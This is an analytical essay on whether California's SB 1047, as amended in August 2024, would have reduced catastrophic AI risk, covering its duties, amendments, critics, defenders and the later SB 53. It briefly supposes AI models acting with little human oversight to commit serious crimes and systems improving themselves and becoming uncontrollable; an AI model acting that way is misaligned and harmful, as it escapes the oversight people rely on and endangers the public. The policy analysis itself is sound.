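# Whether the amended SB 1047 would have meaningfully reduced catastrophic AI risk

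## What SB 1047 required before and after the August 2024 amendments

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or models that commit serious crimes with little human supervision. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, both houses passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. About two weeks before the final votes, Wiener accepted amendments that softened the bill in several places. Would the amended bill have made a catastrophe meaningfully less likely if Newsom had signed it?

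In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1047* (2024) that the bill was aimed at catastrophes that might come from models more advanced than any then known. The committee noted that the bill's risk assessments resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement", so much of SB 1047 turned voluntary promises into legal duties. Developers could train and release a model without a licence or other prior approval from the state, which would receive documents and could sue over a breach.

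### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed an early version on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Assembly committees reworked it over the next two months. The large concessions came on 15 August in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which screens bills for their cost to the state. The California Legislature's list of versions dates the printed changes to 19 August and a further round to 22 August. The Assembly passed the result on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate then had to vote on the changed text, and approved it on 29 August by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it selected models by size and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings.

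"The amended bill" means the enrolled text, which is the version sent to Newsom. The natural comparison is the California Legislature's text of 3 July 2024, the last version before the August amendments. The July text was itself a compromise. In June the committee had proposed that, from 2028, developers would need a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The July text instead required a yearly audit and a report, with no certificate needed before release.

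### Which models, which harms, what plan

The bill applied only to "covered models". A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost itself, but the estimate had to be reasonable. A company also created a new covered model, and took on a developer's duties for it, if it fine-tuned an existing covered model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

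California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) would have reset the thresholds for training operations by January 2027 and every year after. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. The agency could therefore have lowered the operation thresholds as training methods improved, but it could not have covered a new model that cost $60 million to train, however dangerous the model was.

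"Critical harm" is the term that gives the duties their purpose. The enrolled text lists four kinds, and in each a covered model (or a copy or modified version of one) must cause the harm or "materially" enable it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or for which it gives precise instructions;
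- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The text gives no number for "mass casualties", but it does limit which harms count. Harm does not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, or if other software did the damage and the model did not materially contribute. The developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the amended bill, says a judge would apply that condition by asking whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway.

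The safety and security protocol was a developer's written plan for managing these risks from training onwards. The bill specified the topics the plan had to cover but left most of its content to the developer. The plan had to set out protections that would, if they worked, satisfy the developer's duty of care. It also had to identify a testing procedure for both the original model and modified versions, and describe when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The bill did not list mandatory tests or prescribe a level of cybersecurity.

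### The duties that survived

The enrolled text placed the following duties on developers of covered models, with a separate one for companies that operate large computing clusters:

- Before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers.
- Before training, have the means to shut down promptly the training run and every copy under the developer's control.
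- Before training, write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, put senior staff in charge of it, follow it, and review it every year.
- Before release, or any use beyond training and evaluation, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.
- Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it.
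- Refrain from using or releasing the model if it carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- From January 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report with redactions.
- Send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first use or release and annually afterwards.
- Report AI safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These are events such as the theft of a model or the failure of its controls, where the event demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm.
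- Let employees take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company.
- For cluster operators: identify any customer who uses enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer means to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off.

The customer checks applied to any cluster that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal networking. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

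The duties would have begun in stages. A California law signed in September ordinarily takes effect the following January, so developers would have needed protocols during 2025. Audits and the main fines would have started in January 2026. The bill gave GovOps until January 2027 to issue its rules for auditors, so the first year of audits could have taken place without them.

### What changed in August

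The table compares the July text with the enrolled text on eight points.

| Provision | Text of 3 July 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Fines without harm | Available for any developer violation from 2026, up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat | Same ceilings, but only if the violation causes injury, death, property damage or theft, or poses an imminent risk or threat to public safety; smaller fines on auditors and cluster operators need no harm |
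| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable care to avoid producing one |
| Frontier Model Division | A new state office to review developers' filings, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General | No such office; GovOps sets compute thresholds, auditor rules and guidance |
| Perjury | A senior officer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs a statement of compliance; the bill adds no criminal penalty |
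| Timing of test plans | Specific tests, and results that would suffice, named before training | A testing procedure before training; the specific tests and results on record before release |
| Public disclosure | Full protocol goes to the Division, with no duty to publish it | Developer publishes redacted protocol and audit report; the Attorney General can obtain the full versions |
| Rules for auditors | Audits from 2028, under non-binding guidance | Audits from 2026, under binding rules due by January 2027 |
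| Fine-tuning floor | 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | The same count, plus a cost above $10 million |

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the official reasons for most of these changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He presented the new limit on fines as a response to worries about "premature enforcement", and the end of the Frontier Model Division as a response to worries about overhead. He was defending a bargain his own side had just struck, so his account is better evidence of what the drafters intended by the changes than of how much they weakened the bill. Unlike the limit on fines, the change to injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, expanded enforcement. The July version had allowed them only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat, and the enrolled version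 dropped that condition.

The amendments eliminated the Division and some of its duties. Under the July text, its staff would have reviewed every developer's yearly certification, published summary findings and anonymised incident reports, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It could also have charged developers fees to fund this work. According to Calvin, the Division's three most important tasks went to GovOps: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. None of these involves reading individual companies' filings. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division, survived and grew from five members to nine, with new seats for specialists in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety. But its power in the enrolled text was to approve GovOps's rules and guidance. The filings would have gone to the Attorney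 General, whose lawyers would have had no specialist office to support them.

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care is harder to assess. Under reasonable assurance, a company's protocol had to give grounds for confidence that following it would not result in an unreasonably dangerous model. The July text defined the phrase only as falling short of "full certainty or practical certainty". Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, concerns the company's conduct. It means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, so a company could meet it and still end up with a dangerous model. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, published by Brookings, expected the change to bring "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

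That seems right about the direction, but two details of the enrolled text complicate it. First, the factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care include the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, so industry practice would have helped set the standard. Second, the ban on using or releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after the August amendments, and it does not mention care. Its wording did loosen, from a risk that the model "can cause or enable" such harm to a risk that it "will cause or materially enable" it.

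Calvin's reason for the change to test plans is that testing is iterative, and a developer may not know before training which tests a model will need. The drawback is that a company no longer had to commit to a pass mark before it had spent $100 million and had a finished product to sell.

The $10 million floor for fine-tuning protected small companies that build on other people's models, but it also left a gap. The July text counted every smaller fine-tune of a covered model as a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. The enrolled text added the $10 million floor to that definition too. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters probably did not intend this, since cheap fine-tuning is one way to strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. A judge might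 have closed the gap, because the protocol still had to address "post-training modifications", which include fine-tuning, and courts were required to construe the act liberally.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Calvin tied the new duty to publish protocols and audit reports directly to the loss of the Division, because without a state office to receive the documents, they would go to the public instead. The July text would have given complete copies to the Division alone, as the specialist office. The enrolled text gave the public copies with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and let the Attorney General request the unredacted versions.

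The amendments also tightened the rules for auditors. GovOps would issue binding regulations, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance, and an auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation could be fined. The mark-up in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) shows that the start date for audits moved from 2028 to 2026, a change that Calvin's overview omits.

Some amendments that drew less notice broadened the bill. The July definition of a critical cyberattack covered a model "providing precise instructions", and the enrolled version added a model that conducts the attack itself. The exception for public information no longer covered material that only an expert could have pieced together from obscure papers. The July ban on unreasonably risky models applied only to commercial or public use, while the enrolled ban applied to any use beyond training, evaluation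 or legal compliance. It would therefore have covered a company using such a model for its own engineering before releasing it.

The amendments kept most of the paperwork required of developers but changed who would check it. Private auditors, employees, outside readers of the published documents, and the courts would have done this instead of a state office. Whether this could have prevented any harm depends on how each of them would have acted.

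### SB 53, the law California passed instead

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It is the closest thing to a test of SB 1047's ideas, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they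 use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps fines at $1 million per violation, far below the $10 million or more that SB 1047 could have imposed for a first violation. But it lets the Attorney General seek a fine even if no harm has occurred, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. SB 53 does not require audits, because legislators removed a plan to require them from 2030. It also has no duty of reasonable care, only a nonbinding finding, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

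### What "meaningfully reduced" can mean

A law of this kind lowers the chance of a catastrophe only if it changes what someone does. For example, a company might test more thoroughly or postpone a release, or an employee might speak up who would otherwise have kept quiet. Any change has to be measured against what happened without the law, which means developers' voluntary practices in 2025, and those practices plus SB 53 from January 2026. Requiring what every large developer already does adds little, except that it stops a company from quietly dropping the practice later. Against that baseline, the amended bill could have reduced risk in five ways.

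1. State action before harm. The Attorney General learns from a filing, an audit, an incident report or an employee that a developer is about to do something dangerous, and a court stops it in time. This takes information, people able to understand it, and a legal power that works before anyone gets hurt.

2. Fear of liability. A company expects to pay heavily after a disaster and so spends more on preventing one. Ordinary negligence law already gives it some reason to, and the bill's contribution is whatever it would have added.

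3. Disclosure. Once a protocol is public, researchers, customers and journalists can compare it with rival protocols and with the company's conduct. The prospect of that comparison may lead the company to write a better plan, or to keep to the one it has. It may also lead the company to promise less.

4. Outside checks. Independent auditors and protected whistleblowers find problems that the company has missed or would prefer not to mention. How much they find depends on their access and on the standard they check against.

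5. Effects on later law. A signed SB 1047 might have become a floor on which California, other states or Congress built something stronger. It might also have used up the political appetite for regulation and left a weak statute in place for years, in which case this route would have raised the risk.

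## The case that the amended bill would have done little

Some of the harshest judgments on the amended bill came from people who wanted Newsom to sign it. They thought AI might cause a catastrophe, and that the August amendments had removed the parts of the bill most likely to prevent one. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Other critics, most of whom had never liked the bill, called it theatre or saw no real danger for it to reduce. Some of these arguments conflict. Newsom complained of "stringent standards", for example, while the safety advocates thought a rich company could easily defeat them.

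### Supporters who thought the amendments gave away too much

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who works on AI ethics, listed four things the amendments removed from the bill: lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurs, a state agency to monitor compliance, certification under penalty of perjury, and the reasonable-assurance standard.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, quoted her list in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* and built a fuller argument on it. He thought the state could use the amended bill to make a company pay "only after something really bad happens", and could do nothing about obvious negligence before then. In court, the state would have to show a lack of reasonable care, and he expected companies worth billions or trillions of dollars to "make mincemeat of that standard". Any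 case might also take many years. A company considering a risky release would weigh an immediate commercial gain against a distant and uncertain penalty, and might "simply roll the dice".

Marcus noted that he is not a lawyer and offered his view of reasonable care as an impression, citing no case in which a large company had beaten the standard. He still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, partly because he hoped the threat of liability would make even one company think harder about what it was doing.

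A commenter on *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, argued that the standard could fail even if the courts applied it properly. After a disaster, a company's best defence would be that it did what its competitors did, so every company would have a reason to file much the same protocol. If that protocol had a flaw, they would all fail in the same way and probably all escape liability. The commenter thought this would be worse than having no law. The enrolled text gives the worry some basis, since industry practice would have helped set the standard.

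Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha (2024), who founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, criticized the amended bill in *California SB 1047*. They compared it to holding an offshore oil driller accountable for negligence only after a disastrous spill, which does nothing to make the drilling safe. The comparison suits catastrophes, because a fine cannot undo them. But Eleveld and Jaisimha were wrong to write that the bill's requirements had become suggestions, since the enrolled text kept the duties mandatory. Their comparison also assumes that the state had to wait for harm, whereas Anthropic (2024), an AI developer that had pressed for the amendments, complained that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions earlier.

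*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a LessWrong forum post written before the August changes, describes what an early lawsuit could have achieved. If a company submitted a grossly inadequate testing plan, the Attorney General could take it to court, where the remedies included shutting down the model and deleting its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The post describes this as the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe in advance, but says it is very unclear how often it would work, since much might depend on who staffed the Frontier Model Division. Without the Division, courts might have to judge testing plans themselves, and they have no experts in the field.

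The same author expected the bill to have "much less effect on the world", for good or ill, if legislators accepted everything Anthropic had asked for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #78*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, counted six major requests and judged that Anthropic got three in full and most of two others, but not the one concerning customer checks by cloud providers. The prediction therefore applies only partly to the enrolled text, especially since the limits on early enforcement stopped short of what Anthropic wanted.

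A reader of the LessWrong post argued that liability after the fact could not replace early enforcement. A developer with $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has good reason to avoid causing it. If its model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe, it can still lose only $5 billion, or just over 1% of the damage. The rest falls on other people and gives the company no financial reason to be careful. The reader proposed penalising companies for creating the risk, as regulators do with nuclear plants that follow unsafe practices but have no accident. The argument is weaker if several smaller disasters come first, because developers could pay for those and would have a reason to prevent them.

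Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, had much the same concern. He pointed out that if a disaster kills everyone or ruins the company, nobody can hold the company to account, and one that survives can stall a lawsuit for years. But he considered the position "less dire and toothless" than Marcus did. He thought the amended bill would do less good than the July version but had a better ratio of benefits to costs.

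Two other reactions that Mowshowitz collected come closer to estimating the bill's effect on risk. David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, thought the bill was now "unlikely to materially reduce risk from dangerous models". The journalist Kelsey Piper still considered it better than no law, especially for its whistleblower protections, but thought the latest changes were bad for its core purpose of overseeing extremely powerful systems. Both were passing remarks, without a number or a worked-out argument.

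### How much the bill added to what already existed

Aaronson supported the bill and had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed it. He wrote that SB 1047 "does remarkably little" for a bill people were fighting over so fiercely. His summary covered the safety plan, the whistleblower protections and lawsuits after a catastrophe, though he presumed such lawsuits were already possible. It left out the yearly audits and the injunctions, so it understated what the bill would do.

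Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that on liability the bill mostly clarified what was probably already the law, which is that AI developers owe reasonable care like everyone else. He thought the clarification was valuable because the law cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them. The largest AI companies, however, have lawyers who presumably know this already. Wiener's own defence of the bill also made it sound modest. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he said it simply required companies to do the safety testing they had repeatedly promised.

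Consumer Watchdog backed the bill, but its *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* noted that companies would still largely report on their own safety practices. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211* described two ways reporting might fail. A company might play down its model's ability to do original AI research, or officials might ignore a whistleblower's clear warning because they lacked the time or technical knowledge to understand why it mattered. The commenter still thought the bill would help at the margin. They regretted that the political fight had taken up most of the attention and that so few people had written about the bill's effect on risk.

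Share prices are some indirect evidence that the bill would have done little. On 17 September the odds on Polymarket, a prediction market, that the bill would be signed fell from 46% to 20%, yet Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in technology shares that day, and no major movement after the veto. He took this as proof that the bill had never threatened the industry. It is also consistent with investors not expecting the bill to change what AI companies did. But this is weak evidence about safety, because better tests or tighter security could matter a great deal and still cost too little to affect the value of Nvidia or Google.

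Aaronson, who supported the bill, thought a law of this kind would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond step by step, a condition that the other supporters mostly left out. He wrote that the bill might look like "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank" to people who expect AI systems to begin improving themselves and to become uncontrollable very quickly.

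### Newsom's "false sense of security"

Newsom (2024) gave his reasons in a message to the Senate. He wrote that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He did not explain how this false sense of security would change the public's behaviour.

In his veto message, Newsom did not complain that the duties were too weak or mention the August amendments. He thought the bill too strict in one respect, since it would hold a large model to demanding standards even when it performed "the most basic functions". Only his objection to which models the bill covered supports the case that it would have done little.

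In June, two months before the main amendments, legislators changed the definition of a covered model. The earlier wording included any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if it took less computing. The new wording dropped that test and added a $100 million cost threshold. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, explained that the law would now weaken over time instead of growing stronger, because computing gets cheaper and better methods get more out of each operation. Jack Clark of Anthropic had roughly estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips, so the cost threshold was already close to mattering. Mowshowitz hoped the change would make little practical difference, since he expected the biggest developers to spend far more than $100 million.

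Small models can also gain abilities from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ashwinee Panda, responding to the veto, called Newsom's concern prescient because more people were following the leading companies in using this technique. Another gap was that the bill's shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as those of models that anyone can download. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, conceded that such copies could still be a serious problem in practice.

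Newsom's critics replied that he had never wanted a stricter bill. Mowshowitz noted that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier. He and Piper both argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader version. Michael Cohen pointed out that Newsom could have asked Wiener's office for a tougher bill at any stage, or signed this one and extended it to smaller models later. Mowshowitz found one person, the policy writer Dean Ball, who accepted at least some of Newsom's explanation.

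Newsom's later actions give the critics some support. He asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop guardrails for how people deploy AI. Mowshowitz expected this to lead to rules about particular uses, which he thought would do nothing about catastrophic risk, because people can turn a capable general model to almost any purpose once it is available. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier models that also leaves small models out of its main duties. This suggests that the gap in coverage was not the deciding reason for his veto, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about small models.

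### Theatre, and risks too speculative to reduce

Dane Grace, who works at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, told SC Media that the bill was "a complete piece of theater" that would accomplish "next to nothing". His main concrete objection was to ask who would evaluate reasonable care. He also said the bill would penalise small companies and help large ones, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it would do almost nothing. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the August amendments "window dressing", but he meant that they had failed to fix a harmful bill, not that the bill was too weak. Wiener denied that the bill was merely symbolic. He told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve its chances during a state budget deficit, and that he would not have accepted amendments that made it weak.

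Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED, "I don't think this bill will make AI safer". He thought legislators should regulate particular applications of AI with concrete risks rather than hypothetical dangers of the technology. Before the amendments, AI researchers at several California universities signed a statement calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" (CalChamber, 2024). Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, considered the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and was unsure that the benefits justified the costs. Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat in Congress, acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still found little evidence to justify it.

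These objections have little to do with the provisions the legislature removed in August. If the danger is negligible, the July text would have done no more to reduce it than the enrolled text. Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024) that the case for it depended on a chain of "maybes": models might become too dangerous to release openly, and a well-resourced company might release one anyway. He did not think any of this was certain, but he accepted that if it happened, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to prevent foreseeable harm.

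### The factual claims behind the case

The critics rely on different claims, and some would be enough to sink the bill alone. If the dangerous models fell outside its scope, for instance, even strong duties would have made no difference. If the only problem was slow and uncertain lawsuits, publication and audits might still have lowered the risk. The main claims are these:

- Until someone had suffered harm or faced an imminent threat, the Attorney General had no practical way to make a careless developer change course.
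- A rich developer could have satisfied the reasonable-care standard cheaply, or dragged out any case, and would have known this when deciding how careful to be.
- The most a company could lose after a disaster was too small, compared with the damage or with the profit from going ahead, to affect its decisions.
- Ordinary negligence law and the companies' own promises already gave them nearly all the reasons for caution that the bill would have provided.
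- Companies could have written protocols loose enough to allow whatever they already planned to do.
- Without the Frontier Model Division, nobody in state government would have had the time and expertise to spot a dangerous plan or act on a whistleblower's warning.
- Much of the danger would have come from models below the thresholds, or from copies that their developers did not control.
- Catastrophic risk from AI was either negligible or likely to arrive too suddenly for a law like this to help.

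## The case that what remained would still have lowered risk

Anthropic (2024), which had pressed for many of the August amendments, argued in July that the stricter bill could misdirect safety work. If so, the amendments removed a hazard along with some protection, and the amended bill might have lowered risk by more than the July text. Most other defenders of the amended bill claimed only that companies would have behaved more carefully with the law than without it, even if the amendments had weakened it.

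### Why Anthropic wanted less enforcement before harm

In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic accepted the need for a law because it expected models capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and thought private companies had too little incentive to manage the risk. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core": developers of the most advanced models should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work.

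Anthropic objected to officials judging the content of companies' safety plans before anything had gone wrong. The July text's reasonable-assurance standard, backed by early fines, would have let them do so. Companies would also have had to consider guidance that the state had not yet written. Anthropic thought this approach might suit a mature industry, but not AI safety, where best practices were still a matter of original research.

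Anthropic argued from its own experience. Less than a year earlier it had adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had worked on the policy for months, yet the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. A new state office with no experience of building such models could easily have made worse mistakes, and companies would have had to comply anyway. They might have kept running a test that officials favoured after researchers had found that it missed the real danger. Anthropic warned of "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

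Anthropic proposed a system of deterrence. The state would require each company to have a safety plan but let the company decide what was in it. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or carry out its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack on its machine, but it thought AI developers differed because they can train a model to refuse.

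The argument works better against detailed, binding rules than against the July text. In *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, an August 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin, the sponsors' lawyer, pointed out that the Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance to developers, not mandatory rules. Any rigidity would have come from companies' fear of being sued if they ignored the guidance.

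Legislators also weakened the bill more than Anthropic had asked in one respect. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that broke or lied about its own plan, apparently including by fining it, even if no one had been harmed. The enrolled text ruled out the main fines for such violations unless there was harm or imminent danger. SB 53 allows fines in those cases, so it is closer to Anthropic's design. Even someone who fully accepts Anthropic's reasoning could therefore regret that part of the August amendments.

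### Three benefits and some doubts

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now believed that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but added, "we are not certain of this". The letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not formally support the bill.

First, the bill would have required every covered developer to adopt a safety and security protocol and tell the truth about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had similar protocols, but some companies had none and others had been vague. By Anthropic's account, nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results, and it called the requirement a major improvement "with very little downside". Companies that already followed a good plan would have changed little. Most of the gain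 would have come from companies with no plan or a vague one, and from those that might otherwise have dropped a promise when it became inconvenient.

The second benefit was deterrence. The bill would have made it clearer that a developer could share responsibility when others misused its model in foreseeable ways, and that a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol. A company worried about being sued would therefore have had a reason to write a protocol that actually prevented disasters.

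The third was a push to advance the science of reducing risk. Nobody yet knew the best methods, and Anthropic took this as a reason to avoid detailed rules and to get companies to fund the research. Because a court might later ask what dangers a company should have foreseen, the company had a reason to investigate those dangers and plan its safeguards in advance. Anthropic also expected companies to learn from one another's published plans.

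These benefits depend on each other. Anthropic warned that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted a stronger incentive, which in this bill was liability. If the threat of liability was as weak as Marcus and others believed, the bill would lose much of the second and third benefits, and the first would be less useful.

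Timing is another difficulty, because the danger could arrive before anyone knew which rules to write. Anthropic thought serious misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biology might be possible in as little as one to three years, while the field might be ready for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three. A flexible law makes sense for that period, but a badly chosen plan could also do the most damage then.

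Anthropic's remaining doubts about the amended bill were mostly about too much enforcement. It feared that GovOps's binding rules for auditors might be used to dictate safety practices indirectly, and that badly run audits would neglect the most important risks. It called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach". It also disliked the customer checks for cloud providers, the breadth of the whistleblower protections, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In July it had asked for 15 days, the ordinary deadline that SB 53 later set. Anthropic would have had to obey the amended bill, and it evidently thought the state kept some power to act early.

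Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It already had a plan much like the one the bill required, so complying would have been easier for it than for a rival starting from nothing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours on 19 August, Calvin said that companies asking for regulation often want the state to make everyone else do what they already do, and to let them certify their own compliance. He was talking about the industry in general, and he credited Anthropic with negotiating in detail when others simply lobbied against the bill.

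### Publication as the main gain

Mowshowitz argued that the main thing the bill would add to existing law was transparency. A developer would have to publish its plan, explain its choices and assess the remaining risks. Outsiders could then look for mistakes and warn the company. If the company ignored them, they could apply public pressure, and in a bad enough case the Attorney General could go to court. He hoped that companies would write better plans because they expected this scrutiny.

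He also expected outsiders to examine and repeat the safety tests. The enrolled text did not guarantee that, because developers had to record the tests in detail but did not have to publish those records.

Publication could also help after a disaster. Aaronson had presumed that victims could already sue a careless developer, and Mowshowitz agreed. But the bill would have given victims a written plan, a risk assessment and an audit to compare with what the company did, and the Attorney General could also have sued. Mowshowitz thought this made it more likely that a negligent company would have to pay, and that a careful one could show it had been careful.

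His best reply to the complaint that the bill merely repeated existing duties is that it might still have stopped some releases. He argued that it would slow AI down substantially only if a company wanted to release a model, could not do so with reasonable care, and would have released it anyway without the law. Those releases are the most likely to end in catastrophe, so the law could be worth a great deal even if it changed only one such decision. For that to happen, the company would first have to recognise the danger or expect someone else to.

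Mowshowitz found the new limit on fines "rather scary", but he thought governments most lacked visibility, and the bill would have supplied some. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, went further, calling the amended version less ambitious but "probably better overall". He had worried that some earlier drafts gave too much power to a state board that might misuse it. He said he would sign the bill if he were governor, though he thought the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was too high.

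### What people inside the companies valued

The bill's publication requirement and whistleblower protections might have exposed the kind of conduct that two former OpenAI employees described. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures, fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and pressed departing staff to give up the right to criticise it, under threat of losing equity worth millions of dollars.

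They valued three provisions of the amended bill:

- the duty to publish a safety and security protocol;
- protection for employees who warn the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- possible penalties for a company that misleads the public, if this leads to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Their Indian example shows how the first two could work together. If the law required a company to follow its protocol, a release that broke the protocol would be a violation, and an employee could report it without losing their job. But the company would not have faced one of the bill's main fines if the release harmed nobody and posed no imminent danger. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but did not say which. They still thought the bill added something important to the promises companies had made to the White House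 and at a summit in Seoul, because companies would have to show the public that they were keeping them.

A larger group of employees supported the bill in September, when it was on Newsom's desk. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They said companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm, and could put reasonable protections in place. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling systems smarter than people. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number at 113 on publication, and cited a report that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill.

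Those 37 had something to lose by signing, and people who build these models are well placed to know which tests are practical, so their statement is decent evidence that developers could have complied with the bill. It is much weaker evidence of how much the bill would have reduced risk, which is not discussed in the quoted passages.

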